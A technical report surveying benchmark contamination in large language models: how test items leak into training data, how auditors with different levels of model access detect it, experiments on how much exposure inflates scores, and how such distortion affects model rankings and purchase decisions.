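# Detecting and measuring benchmark contamination with different levels of access to the model

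## What is benchmark contamination, and what can an auditor see?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models are trained on very large collections of text, and benchmark contamination occurs when this training data includes the test items or close variants of them. The model's score may then reflect prior exposure instead of ability.

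A benchmark score is useful as evidence of a wider ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports a claim about that ability. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The claim is about multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer. The problems are a sample from a much larger set that someone could have written, and a model that solves 90% of a representative sample should solve about 90% of the rest. This inference fails if the developers trained the model on half of the sample, including the answers.

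OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. An auditor can't tell from the score alone whether a model had this advantage. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Both better models and exposure to the tasks would raise the pass rate, and the two percentages don't show how much of the rise came from each.

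### How test items reach the training data

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller, selected datasets, such as sample answers to imitate or problems with checkable solutions. Test items can enter the training data at either stage.

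SWE-bench Verified is an example of contamination through pretraining. Its 500 tasks come from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, and many model developers train on open-source code. OpenAI probed three frontier models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. People also copy benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets after release, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). The same paper warns that even a benchmark behind an access gate can reach a model indirectly, for instance through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Testing can also leak a benchmark, because researchers who type test items into a company's chat interface give those items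 to the company. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in this way.

Post-training data can contain test items by mistake. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the data for reinforcement learning, a late training step that rewards correct answers. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles, and the Olmo team had reported scores on it. The team has since fixed the error.

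### Four ways for one item to leak

An invented test item reads, "When did the Tarn Valley observatory retire its brass telescope, and why?" The reference answer is "1931, because frost had cracked the mounting." The author wrote the item after reading an article on the valley's history.

| Form of leak | What the training data contains |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | The question and the answer, word for word, in a copied test file |
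| Paraphrase | "What made the Tarn Valley astronomers give up their brass telescope, and in what year? Frost damage to the mount, in 1931." |
| Answer without its question | "1931, because frost had cracked the mounting", in a list of answers |
| Source document | The article on the history of the valley |

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. They call the paraphrase "noising" and the answer without its question "masking". Masking matters mainly where the answer has content of its own, as the line about frost does. A model would learn nothing about the correct answers from a leaked column of bare "yes" and "no" labels.

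Researchers disagree about whether the reverse case, in which questions leak without answers, counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues generally do not count it, though they expect it to help the model somewhat, much as other text from the same subject area would. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, do count it. They call it input contamination and distinguish it from leaks that include the answer. The distinction matters in practice because a leaked question can trigger a detector that checks for familiar text even if the answer was never in the training data.

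Paraphrased benchmark items are fairly common in practice, and a search for exact wording can miss them. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 passages that matched benchmark items only in a "soft" search, which tolerates changed words. A manual check confirmed that several had the same content in different words, including a passage on direct and alternating current. How much a variant can differ and still count as a duplicate depends on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broad one, in which a training example is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. Under that definition, ordinary code that flattens a nested list duplicates a test item that asks for such a function.

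Angulo and colleagues distinguish the source document from the other cases by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the leak. It would have for the verbatim copy, the paraphrase and the bare answer, but not for the history article, which was public before anyone wrote the item. In the sense that matters for most detection work, exposure means that the training data contains a benchmark item or a close variant of it, so the article alone does not count.

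Angulo and colleagues build a taxonomy of five types on this idea, ordered by the safeguard each defeats. In direct contamination, the training data contains the item itself, in any form. In derivative contamination, it contains the material behind the item, such as the history article. Temporal contamination arises when the training data reports an event that the item asks the model to predict. In distributional contamination, the item is new, but its pattern appears so often in the training data that the model can bypass the reasoning the item should test. The fifth type, acquired contamination, covers answers that an agent finds during the test, for example by searching the web. It is outside this report's subject because it does not involve the training data.

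Under this scheme, a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues also use the scheme as the basis for a disclosure form they propose for published scores. The boundaries between the types are hard to apply, however. Two outside coders used a manual based on the types to record which safeguards published evaluations mention. Their agreement on each variable ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The zeros are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because the documents hardly ever mention derivative or distributional contamination, and the measure drops towards zero when nearly every entry is the same, even if the coders mostly agree.

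### Four kinds of access

An auditor, here anyone who checks a model for contamination, can use only the methods that the available access permits.

| Access | What the auditor can inspect | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The training data itself | The developer; everyone, for the few models with published data |
| White-box | The model's weights, and so its activations and gradients | The developer; users of open-weight models |
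| Gray-box | The probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text, without its internals | Users of open-weight models; customers of the services that return them |
| Black-box | Only the text that the model produces | Any customer of an application programming interface (API), the paid connection to a hosted model |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a text, and gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter its error on that text. An auditor with the weights can also compute the probabilities and generate text, so white-box access includes the gray-box and black-box kinds. Corpus access is separate from these three kinds. For example, anyone can download the weights of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, but its developers have not published the training data.

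Outsiders who audit the leading commercial models mostly have the kinds of access at the bottom of the table. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Tells* that these models' APIs expose little or no probability information. Even the outside experts whom companies invite to test for dangerous capabilities often get only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

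Surveys use the terms "white-box" and "gray-box" differently. Ravaut and colleagues first separate known from unknown training data, then define white-box, gray-box and black-box access much as the table does. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classify methods that search the training data as white-box detection. Charnock and colleagues classify some access to activations as gray-box and treat training data as information about the model, separate from access to it. Readers therefore have to check whether a "white-box detection" method needs a model that anyone can download or a dataset that only the developer holds.

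### How to read a detector's result

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Auditors usually work with the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, because the log-probabilities of the tokens in a passage add up to the log-probability of the whole passage. If the text so far reads "1931, because frost had cracked the", a model trained on the observatory item might give "mounting" a probability of 0.5, which is a log-probability of about −0.7. A model that was not trained on the item might give the same word a probability of 0.01, or a log-probability of about −4.6.

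Membership inference means trying to decide whether a given text was in a model's training data from the model's behavior, such as the probabilities it assigns to the text. A model can also assign high probabilities to text it never trained on, because some sentences are easy to predict. The auditor therefore needs clean controls, which are items that the model certainly never trained on and that otherwise resemble the benchmark items.

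Suppose a detector averages the log-probabilities over each item and flags the item if the average exceeds a cutoff. It flags 30 of 100 items that were in the training data and 5 of 100 that were not. Its false-positive rate, the share of unseen items it wrongly flags, is 5%. Its power, the probability that it reports contamination when contamination is present, is 30% for a single item. A lower cutoff would raise both figures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) summarizes performance over all cutoffs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect separation.

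AUROC can hide differences that matter to someone who wants few false alarms. Lau and colleagues compared two methods for detecting whether a model had seen a whole dataset and found almost equal AUROCs, 0.961 and 0.952. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the first method caught 69.8% of the seen datasets and the second caught 89.3%.

The auditor runs the imaginary detector on a benchmark of 100 items with an unknown history, and it flags 12. If the model had seen none of the items, the auditor would expect about 5 flags, and 12 or more would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. This 0.4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there had been no exposure. It is not the probability that the benchmark is clean. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the clean controls and on the assumption that the items behave independently.

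Pooling many items in this way is a dataset-level test. It can give strong evidence about the benchmark while leaving single items in doubt. If the model had seen 28 of the 100 items, the test would produce 12 flags on average, of which between three and four would be false. The test's power depends heavily on how many items the model had seen. If the auditor reports contamination at ten or more flags, a clean benchmark will be wrongly reported about 3% of the time. The audit will detect contamination about 79% of the time when 28 items were exposed, but only about 9% of the time when 5 were.

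Repeated testing needs a further correction, because an auditor who checks 40 clean combinations of model and benchmark at a 5% threshold should expect two false alarms. In *ConStat*, a performance-based contamination test, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) used a standard statistical procedure to hold the expected share of false alarms among their reported findings to 5%.

### Three separate questions

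The word "contamination" often conflates three questions: whether the model was trained on the item, whether that changed the score, and whether the audit could have detected it. This is partly because researchers base their definitions on different questions. Membership inference addresses only the first, and Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) stress in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that such methods work only as well as their assumptions hold. *ConStat* starts from the second question and, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, counts overlap as contamination only if it improves performance.

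The observatory item shows that these questions can have different answers. A model that had already learned the facts from the history article may get the same score whether or not it was also trained on a verbatim copy of the test. A good detector would flag the copy, but the distortion, which is the difference between the model's score and the score it would have got without exposure, would then be zero. How serious a distortion is also depends on the decisions that people base on the score. A second model may have been trained on only the paraphrase and answered correctly because of it. Its score is too high, but a test that looks for the exact wording can easily miss the cause. Spiesberger and colleagues make this point about memorization tests in general, since most of them match strings.

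The third question is more about the audit than the model. In the numerical example, the same detector with the same false-positive rate found one case of exposure most of the time and missed another nine times in ten. Angulo and colleagues call detection a floor, meaning that it can establish a problem but can't rule one out. How much a negative result shows depends on the test's power to detect the amount and form of exposure that the auditor has reason to worry about. Few people who report a clean benchmark can know that power without measuring it.

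## How much does exposure change a score?

Exposure distorts a benchmark score through its effects on single items. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability 0.9, and would have done so with probability 0.6 if its developers had left that item out of the training data and changed nothing else. The effect on that item is then 0.3, or 30 percentage points. If Y(1) is the probability of a correct answer with exposure and Y(0) the probability without it, the effect is

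τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect per exposed item is the average of τ over all exposed items. For a single item, τ can be zero or negative.

A real model has only one training history, so nobody can observe its score both with and without exposure to the test items. Comparing the items it saw with those it did not is a poor substitute, because widely copied items may also be easier. The same problem affects estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items judged clean. Experimenters avoid this problem by training matched models with and without the test items, or by choosing at random which items go into the training data.

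### LeakScale: exposure to answers that cannot be derived

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) introduces new tasks that don't give a model enough information to work out the answer. One task asks for the table records whose value is at least some threshold. The model sees the task, an arbitrary key and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9). A private registry links the key to the correct threshold. A program puts the model's choice into prewritten code and checks the results on hidden test data. Singh kept a task only if one choice passed every hidden test and each of the other three failed at least a quarter of them.

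Half of these 2,048 task families are in the database language SQL and half are in Python. Each family has three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and an "isomorphic" version that renames the tables or data fields but keeps the program's structure.

Singh tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, which have about 7 and 31 billion parameters, or trainable weights. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. Adapter A learned the registry entries for half of the families, and adapter B learned the entries for the other half. Both also trained on the same unrelated background material. Every family was therefore exposed in exactly one adapter, and the effect for a model and language is a paired average over N = 1,024 families:

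effect = (1/N) × Σ (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter)

The sum runs over the families, and each accuracy is the average of 16 answers. Comparing each family with itself cancels out differences in difficulty. The experiment produced 589,824 answers, including those from the unadapted models and those to the reworded versions.

| Model and language | Unexposed accuracy | Exposed accuracy | Effect, original (points) | Effect, paraphrase (points) | Effect, isomorphic (points) |
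|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Exposure raised the score in every case, and all twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The gain remained after both kinds of rewording. However, rewording is a less demanding test here than on an ordinary benchmark, because all three versions of a task contain the same key. A model that has linked the key to its answer can respond correctly without using the rest of the text. Paraphrased items on ordinary benchmarks usually have no such key.

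The effect sizes depend heavily on the design. Without the registry entry, a model can only guess among four options, so unexposed accuracy is close to 25%. On a real benchmark, models solve many items unaided, so exposure can add less to their accuracy. The training was also intensive, because Singh repeated each registry entry 32 times in each of two formats. Even so, the measured effects are only 4% to 14% of the 75-point gain that perfect recall would have produced.

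Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of their full strength, with a different setting for each row of the table. The two rows with the strongest settings also have the largest effects, so the table can't show which model is more susceptible to contamination. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs. The 512 families in each half may also have interfered with one another during training.

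The experiment is strong evidence that exposure can raise a score, but the size of the gain doesn't carry over to other settings. Singh added the answers by fine-tuning, a form of post-training, whereas an item leaked in pretraining is mixed in with billions of unrelated tokens.

### Copies, model size and the amount of training data

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of exposure during pretraining. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and held out 10,000 questions as controls. They inserted the rest into the training text at random positions, between 4 and 144 times each, and trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch.

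They measure training data in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. It is named after a model whose developers estimated how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Many developers now train on much more data. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on over ten times its Chinchilla amount. The table shows accuracy for models trained on exactly the Chinchilla amount.

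| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

More copies produced a larger effect in every model. At 144 copies all four models were near the maximum score, so the gain was smaller for the larger models, which had started higher. Bordt and colleagues did not test single copies in this experiment because preliminary runs gave differences of only one or two points, which were within the margin of error. They suggest that one copy could add as much as 3 points in the 774-million-parameter model, based on the result for four copies. A single copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of that model's training data.

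Model size and training data vary together in the table. When Bordt and colleagues kept the data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest model's. When they kept the model fixed at 124 million parameters and added data, the effect of twelve copies fell from 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount to no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

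*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model, a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with about 16 and 43 points for the similar-sized model in the table. The effect again grew with size across versions from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run to save computing time, but a separate check found no sign that these affected each other.

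Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied a different task, machine translation, at a larger scale. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and added test sentences to the training data 1, 10 or 100 times. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. When the training data included both the test sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger one. On average, scores were inflated 2.5 times as much in the larger model.

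The larger model's disadvantage here comes partly from shorter training relative to its size. Both models had the same data, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the smaller model and only twice the Chinchilla amount for the larger one. The comparison shows what happens when developers enlarge a model without adding data, but not when they increase both. Kocyigit and colleagues also used only one random starting point and one order of the data, and they warn that the trend may not hold above 8 billion parameters.

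They also found that the effect depends on what is leaked as well as on the number of copies. Leaking only the original sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. Exposure had no measurable effect, even with 100 copies, for three languages that were otherwise absent from the training data. A model seems to need some competence in a language to benefit from a leaked translation.

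Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the amount of training data more directly in *Hubble*, a set of models built for research on memorization. They assigned benchmark items at random to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger dataset, and the larger model memorized items after fewer copies. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

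Wei and colleagues also found cases where exposure did not improve scores or lowered them. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, could not answer the original questions. In *LeakScale*, by contrast, the shared key made the match easy. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun or blank refers to, Wei and colleagues inserted some items in a multiple-choice format and tested them in a fill-in format. Accuracy on those items fell as the number of copies rose.

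Exposure can also change the score on items that the model never saw. In a short test, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training a model on data that included the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set rose by 6.2 points. The answers made up about 1% of the data, a far higher share than in ordinary pretraining. Wei and colleagues used at most 0.08%, and accuracy on the unseen items of their contaminated benchmarks mostly stayed the same or fell. When leaked answers make up a relatively large share of the training data, an auditor can't assume that scores on related unseen items are unaffected.

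### Forgetting during later training

The effect of a leaked item is largest soon after the model trains on it. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with clean data. After five more Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, they could no longer find a difference in accuracy between exposed and held-out questions, even for questions repeated 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new data, the model kept some of its advantage on the exposed questions.

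They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They added four benchmarks, four times each, to the training data of a partly trained version, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then ran 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two benchmarks the difference was no longer significant, and on the other two it was about 2 points. The 1-billion-parameter version followed almost the same forgetting curve with about a sixth of the data, which suggests that the data needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size.

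The effect also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues found that a model did not retain items inserted only in the first quarter of training, while items inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than items spread over the whole run. But Kocyigit and colleagues found the largest final inflation when they spread copies evenly over most of training. In their 8-billion-parameter model, an early burst of 100 copies raised the German-to-English translation score to a peak of about 70 BLEU points, but the score fell to about 40 after about 100,000 more training steps. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for evenly spaced copies. Even spacing is probably the most realistic case for web data, since developers usually shuffle their training text.

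Part of the explanation for forgetting lies in weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. An update made early in training shrinks along with them. After T further steps, the share of the update that remains is

w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

where γ is the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each step, and λ is the strength of the decay. If γλ stays at 0.00003, about 5% of the update remains after 100,000 steps. In the 124-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting was even faster than this formula predicts. They then applied the formula to larger models whose training they could not afford to repeat. It suggests that OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training and that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%. They describe this as a heuristic. An early update can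 still influence a model indirectly by changing the course of later training, and the estimate for Llama assumes a decay setting. It also leaves 90% of that model's training data in which a leak could still have an effect.

Other evidence suggests that forgetting is less complete than these accuracy figures imply. In the newer OLMo-2 model, Bordt and Pawelczyk still found a significant effect from 144 early copies after five Chinchilla amounts of later data. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, adding five copies of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, to the first 2 billion. By the end of training, the contaminated models scored about the same as matched clean models. When Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both on clean data, a gap reappeared.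 It was above 2 points in all but one case and reached 4 points in the smallest model.

If this result holds, a test of the pretrained model can miss an effect that appears in the released model. But the individual gaps are small. The margin of error for a gap on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems can reach 3.8 points by the formula Kocyigit and Yildirim use, so a gap of 2 points could be due to chance. The better evidence is that nearly all the gaps have the same sign.

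The effect also depended on the type of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample solutions, the contaminated models scored higher only on the benchmarks that had leaked. After reinforcement learning, they also scored somewhat higher on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of the gain may reflect real ability. This comparison is imperfect for mathematics because the related benchmark, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K problems.

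### Why leakage can be strong or negligible

These experiments seem to contradict each other. Four copies of a question added about 15 points in one model, and twelve copies added nothing measurable in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain the difference by capacity and incentive. Capacity is the number of parameters, and incentive is how much a model can reduce its training error by memorizing the test. They measure the "dose" of contamination as a proportion:

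dose = benchmark tokens in the training data ÷ all tokens in the training data

The number of copies alone is a poor guide to the effect of exposure, because the effect also depends on the size of the training set. Ten copies of a 100,000-token benchmark make up 0.01% of a training set of 10 billion tokens. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same ten copies make up a share a thousand times smaller, and memorizing the benchmark does very little to reduce the average error.

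The dose explanation in *The Contamination Paradox* fits most of the results. It explains why Wei and colleagues found weaker effects in the larger body of text, and why the effect of twelve copies disappeared as Bordt and colleagues added data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports the same dilution on MATH, a set of competition problems. Capacity explains why effects are larger in bigger models trained on the same data.

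Two training runs with the same dose can have different effects if the copies came early in one and were evenly spaced in the other, or if the leaked items in one had a different format from the test. Adding training data doesn't always lower the dose, because doubling the data with more of the same kind of web pages may also double the number of copies. Removing exact duplicates reduces the number of copies but doesn't remove paraphrases.

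### What remains uncertain for the largest models

The experiments that pretrained models from scratch used at most 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues point out that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. *LeakScale* reached 31 billion parameters, but only by fine-tuning. Estimates for the largest models are therefore extrapolations, and the two main influences work against each other, since a larger model memorizes more from the same data while a larger training set dilutes each copy of the benchmark.

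Across the table of Chinchilla-trained models, greater size more than made up for dilution. Model size and training data both grew about thirteenfold from the smallest model to the largest, so four copies made up about a thirteenth as much of the data. Their effect still rose from 6 points to 16 and then leveled off. Llama 3 405B is about 250 times larger than the biggest model in the table, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far.

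Not all large models are heavily overtrained. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times its Chinchilla amount. At that ratio, a few copies had little effect in small models. Llama 3 405B was trained on only about twice its Chinchilla amount, and the small models still showed large effects at that ratio. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for many commercial models because they know neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens.

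Late exposure is another reason for caution, because earlier text can't make a model forget what it learns afterwards. The copies of ZebraLogic that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement learning material, which the model saw after trillions of tokens of pretraining. The dilution experiments are therefore most reassuring about a few stray copies early in a long pretraining run, and least reassuring about test items in the final stages of training.

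## When is contamination serious?

Contamination is serious when it leads people to make worse decisions. Experiments so far have found gains on exposed items ranging from zero to more than 50 points. Even a large gain can leave the overall score almost unchanged if only a few items were exposed. But when a decision is close, a small change in the score can reverse it.

### From exposed items to the whole score

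Let α be the exposed fraction, which is the share of the benchmark's items that the model was exposed to, and let g be the mean gain per exposed item. If exposure doesn't affect the other items, then on average

distortion = α × g

A model that was trained on 10% of the items and gained 30 points on them scores 3 points too high overall. If the leak also changes accuracy on the remaining items by an average of h, that adds (1 − α) × h to the distortion, where α is the fraction of items the model was trained on.

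If the model would have answered a share p of the exposed items correctly without exposure, the gain g can't exceed 1 − p. Exposure therefore can't raise scores much on a nearly saturated benchmark, where models already score close to the maximum. If the clean score is 95%, exposure to every item adds at most 5 points.

This limit depends on the model's clean accuracy on the exposed items, which may differ from its clean accuracy on the whole benchmark. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard items that specialists wrote under controlled conditions. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's activations, makes a similar assumption. If a model would have solved 90% of the exposed items anyway, exposure to 10% of the benchmark adds at most 1 percentage point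 to its score.

SWE-bench Verified, however, shows that exposure can also help on the hardest items. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, out of 500, that one model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the description doesn't ask for. A model that never saw the original fix has very little chance of passing, so exposure could raise the pass rate on this task by close to 100 points. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on the "edit_only" task mentioned the software release that introduced the parameter. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's score by 6.2 points.

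### Expected distortion

An auditor rarely knows α or g, so the expected distortion is the average of α × g over their plausible pairs of values, weighted by probability. Multiplying the average α by the average g can underestimate the distortion, because the two often rise together. A widely copied benchmark may have both more exposed items and more copies of each.

The following invented estimates are for a model with a clean score of 70%.

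| Scenario | Probability | Exposed fraction | Gain per exposed item | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 50% | 0% | none | 0 points |
| A few early copies | 30% | 10% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Many late copies | 20% | 40% | 25 points | 10 points |

The expected distortion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.15 points, but none of the three scenarios produces a distortion near this average. The distortion has an 80% chance of being negligible and a 20% chance of being very large, and anyone who has to act on the score needs to know both.

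### Decision risk in a choice between two models

Decision risk is the added expected loss from acting on the observed score instead of the clean one:

decision risk = expected loss using the observed score − expected loss using the clean score

A score can mislead even without contamination, because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. Subtracting the second term removes this sampling error and leaves the error due to exposure.

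Suppose a company will buy whichever of two models scores higher on a 1,000-item benchmark. Model A's true accuracy is 70% and model B's is 72%. Model A was trained on a representative 10% of the items and now answers all of them correctly, so its expected score is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%.

Without exposure, B leads by 2 points on average. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference is

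√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) ≈ 2.03 points

The lead is therefore about one standard error, and the company wrongly chooses A about 16% of the time. With exposure, A leads by 1 point on average, and the standard error falls slightly to 1.98 points because A's results on the exposed items no longer vary. The company then wrongly chooses A about 69% of the time. If the loss from choosing A is 2 points of accuracy, the decision risk is (0.69 − 0.16) × 2, or about 1.1 points.

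Treating the two models' scores as independent is a simplification. Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores usually rise and fall together. This makes the comparison more precise, as does a larger benchmark.

| Comparison | Wrong choice without exposure | Wrong choice with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, independent scores | 16% | 69% |
| 1,000 items, correlation of 0.5 between the models' results on an item | 8% | 76% |
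| 10,000 items, independent scores | 0.1% | 95% |

Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias that includes contamination, and random noise. Adding items reduces the noise but not the bias. This makes a clean comparison more reliable, but when a comparison is distorted, the added precision makes the wrong result more consistent.

The three scenarios in the earlier table show why expected distortion can't replace decision risk. If they describe the company's uncertainty about A, the company's chance of wrongly choosing A is 16% in the first scenario, 23% in the second and nearly 100% in the third, with a weighted average of 35%. Treating the distortion as exactly 2.15 points gives 53%, which overstates the risk.

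Exposure can also make the right choice more likely. If B rather than A had been exposed to the items, B's expected score would be 74.8%, and the company would wrongly choose A less than 1% of the time. This benefit would be luck, since the company would not know which model was exposed.

### Three kinds of decision

In a ranking, only the difference between the models' distortions matters. If A and B both saw the same 10% of items and answered all of them correctly, B would still lead by 1.8 points, and the chance of choosing the wrong model would barely change. But the same exposure can distort two models' scores by different amounts. Angulo and colleagues warn that contamination can change the order of models because the inflation depends on model size.

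Rankings are also sensitive to small distortions when the scores are close. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, with the top models' scores bunched together. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 95% and 96% on 1,000 items, and the weaker one saw half of them. If it answers all of those correctly, its expected score rises by only 2.5 points, but the chance of choosing the weaker model rises from about 14% to about 97%. Contamination can therefore change the ranking on a saturated benchmark even though it can't raise scores much. Choosing the wrong model may still do little harm, as in this example, where the true accuracies differ by only 1 point.

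The top places on real leaderboards also appear fragile. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares published rankings with rankings from a statistical model that filters out noise in the scores. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there after this adjustment, but only one of those in the top 1% kept its place. The adjustment covers many sources of error, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

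When a buyer compares a model's score with a fixed threshold, distortions in other models' scores can't cancel the error in that score. If the buyer requires at least 72%, model A passes about 8% of the time without exposure and about 77% with it. If the requirement were 60% or 80%, the same 3-point distortion would hardly ever change the result. A distortion therefore matters most when the true score is just below the threshold.

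A score of 73% could come from a clean model with that accuracy or from an exposed model whose true accuracy is 70%. The buyer should accept the first and reject the second. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) calls a benchmark complete for a decision only if all systems with the same recorded evidence call for the same action. By that standard, the score alone is incomplete because it leaves out the model's exposure history. Assessing decision risk also requires considering how likely each history is and how serious a mistake would be.

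For tracking progress, the important quantity is the change in distortion:

change in score = change in true accuracy + change in distortion

Suppose a developer's old model has a true accuracy of 70% and saw none of the benchmark items. The new one has a true accuracy of 71%, saw 10% of the items and answers those correctly. Its expected score is 73.9%, so a gain of 1 point looks like a gain of 3.9. Equal exposure can make an improvement look smaller, because better models have less to gain from it. If both models saw 10% of the items and answered those correctly, and true accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, the expected score would rise from 73% to 82%, a gain of 9 points instead of 10.

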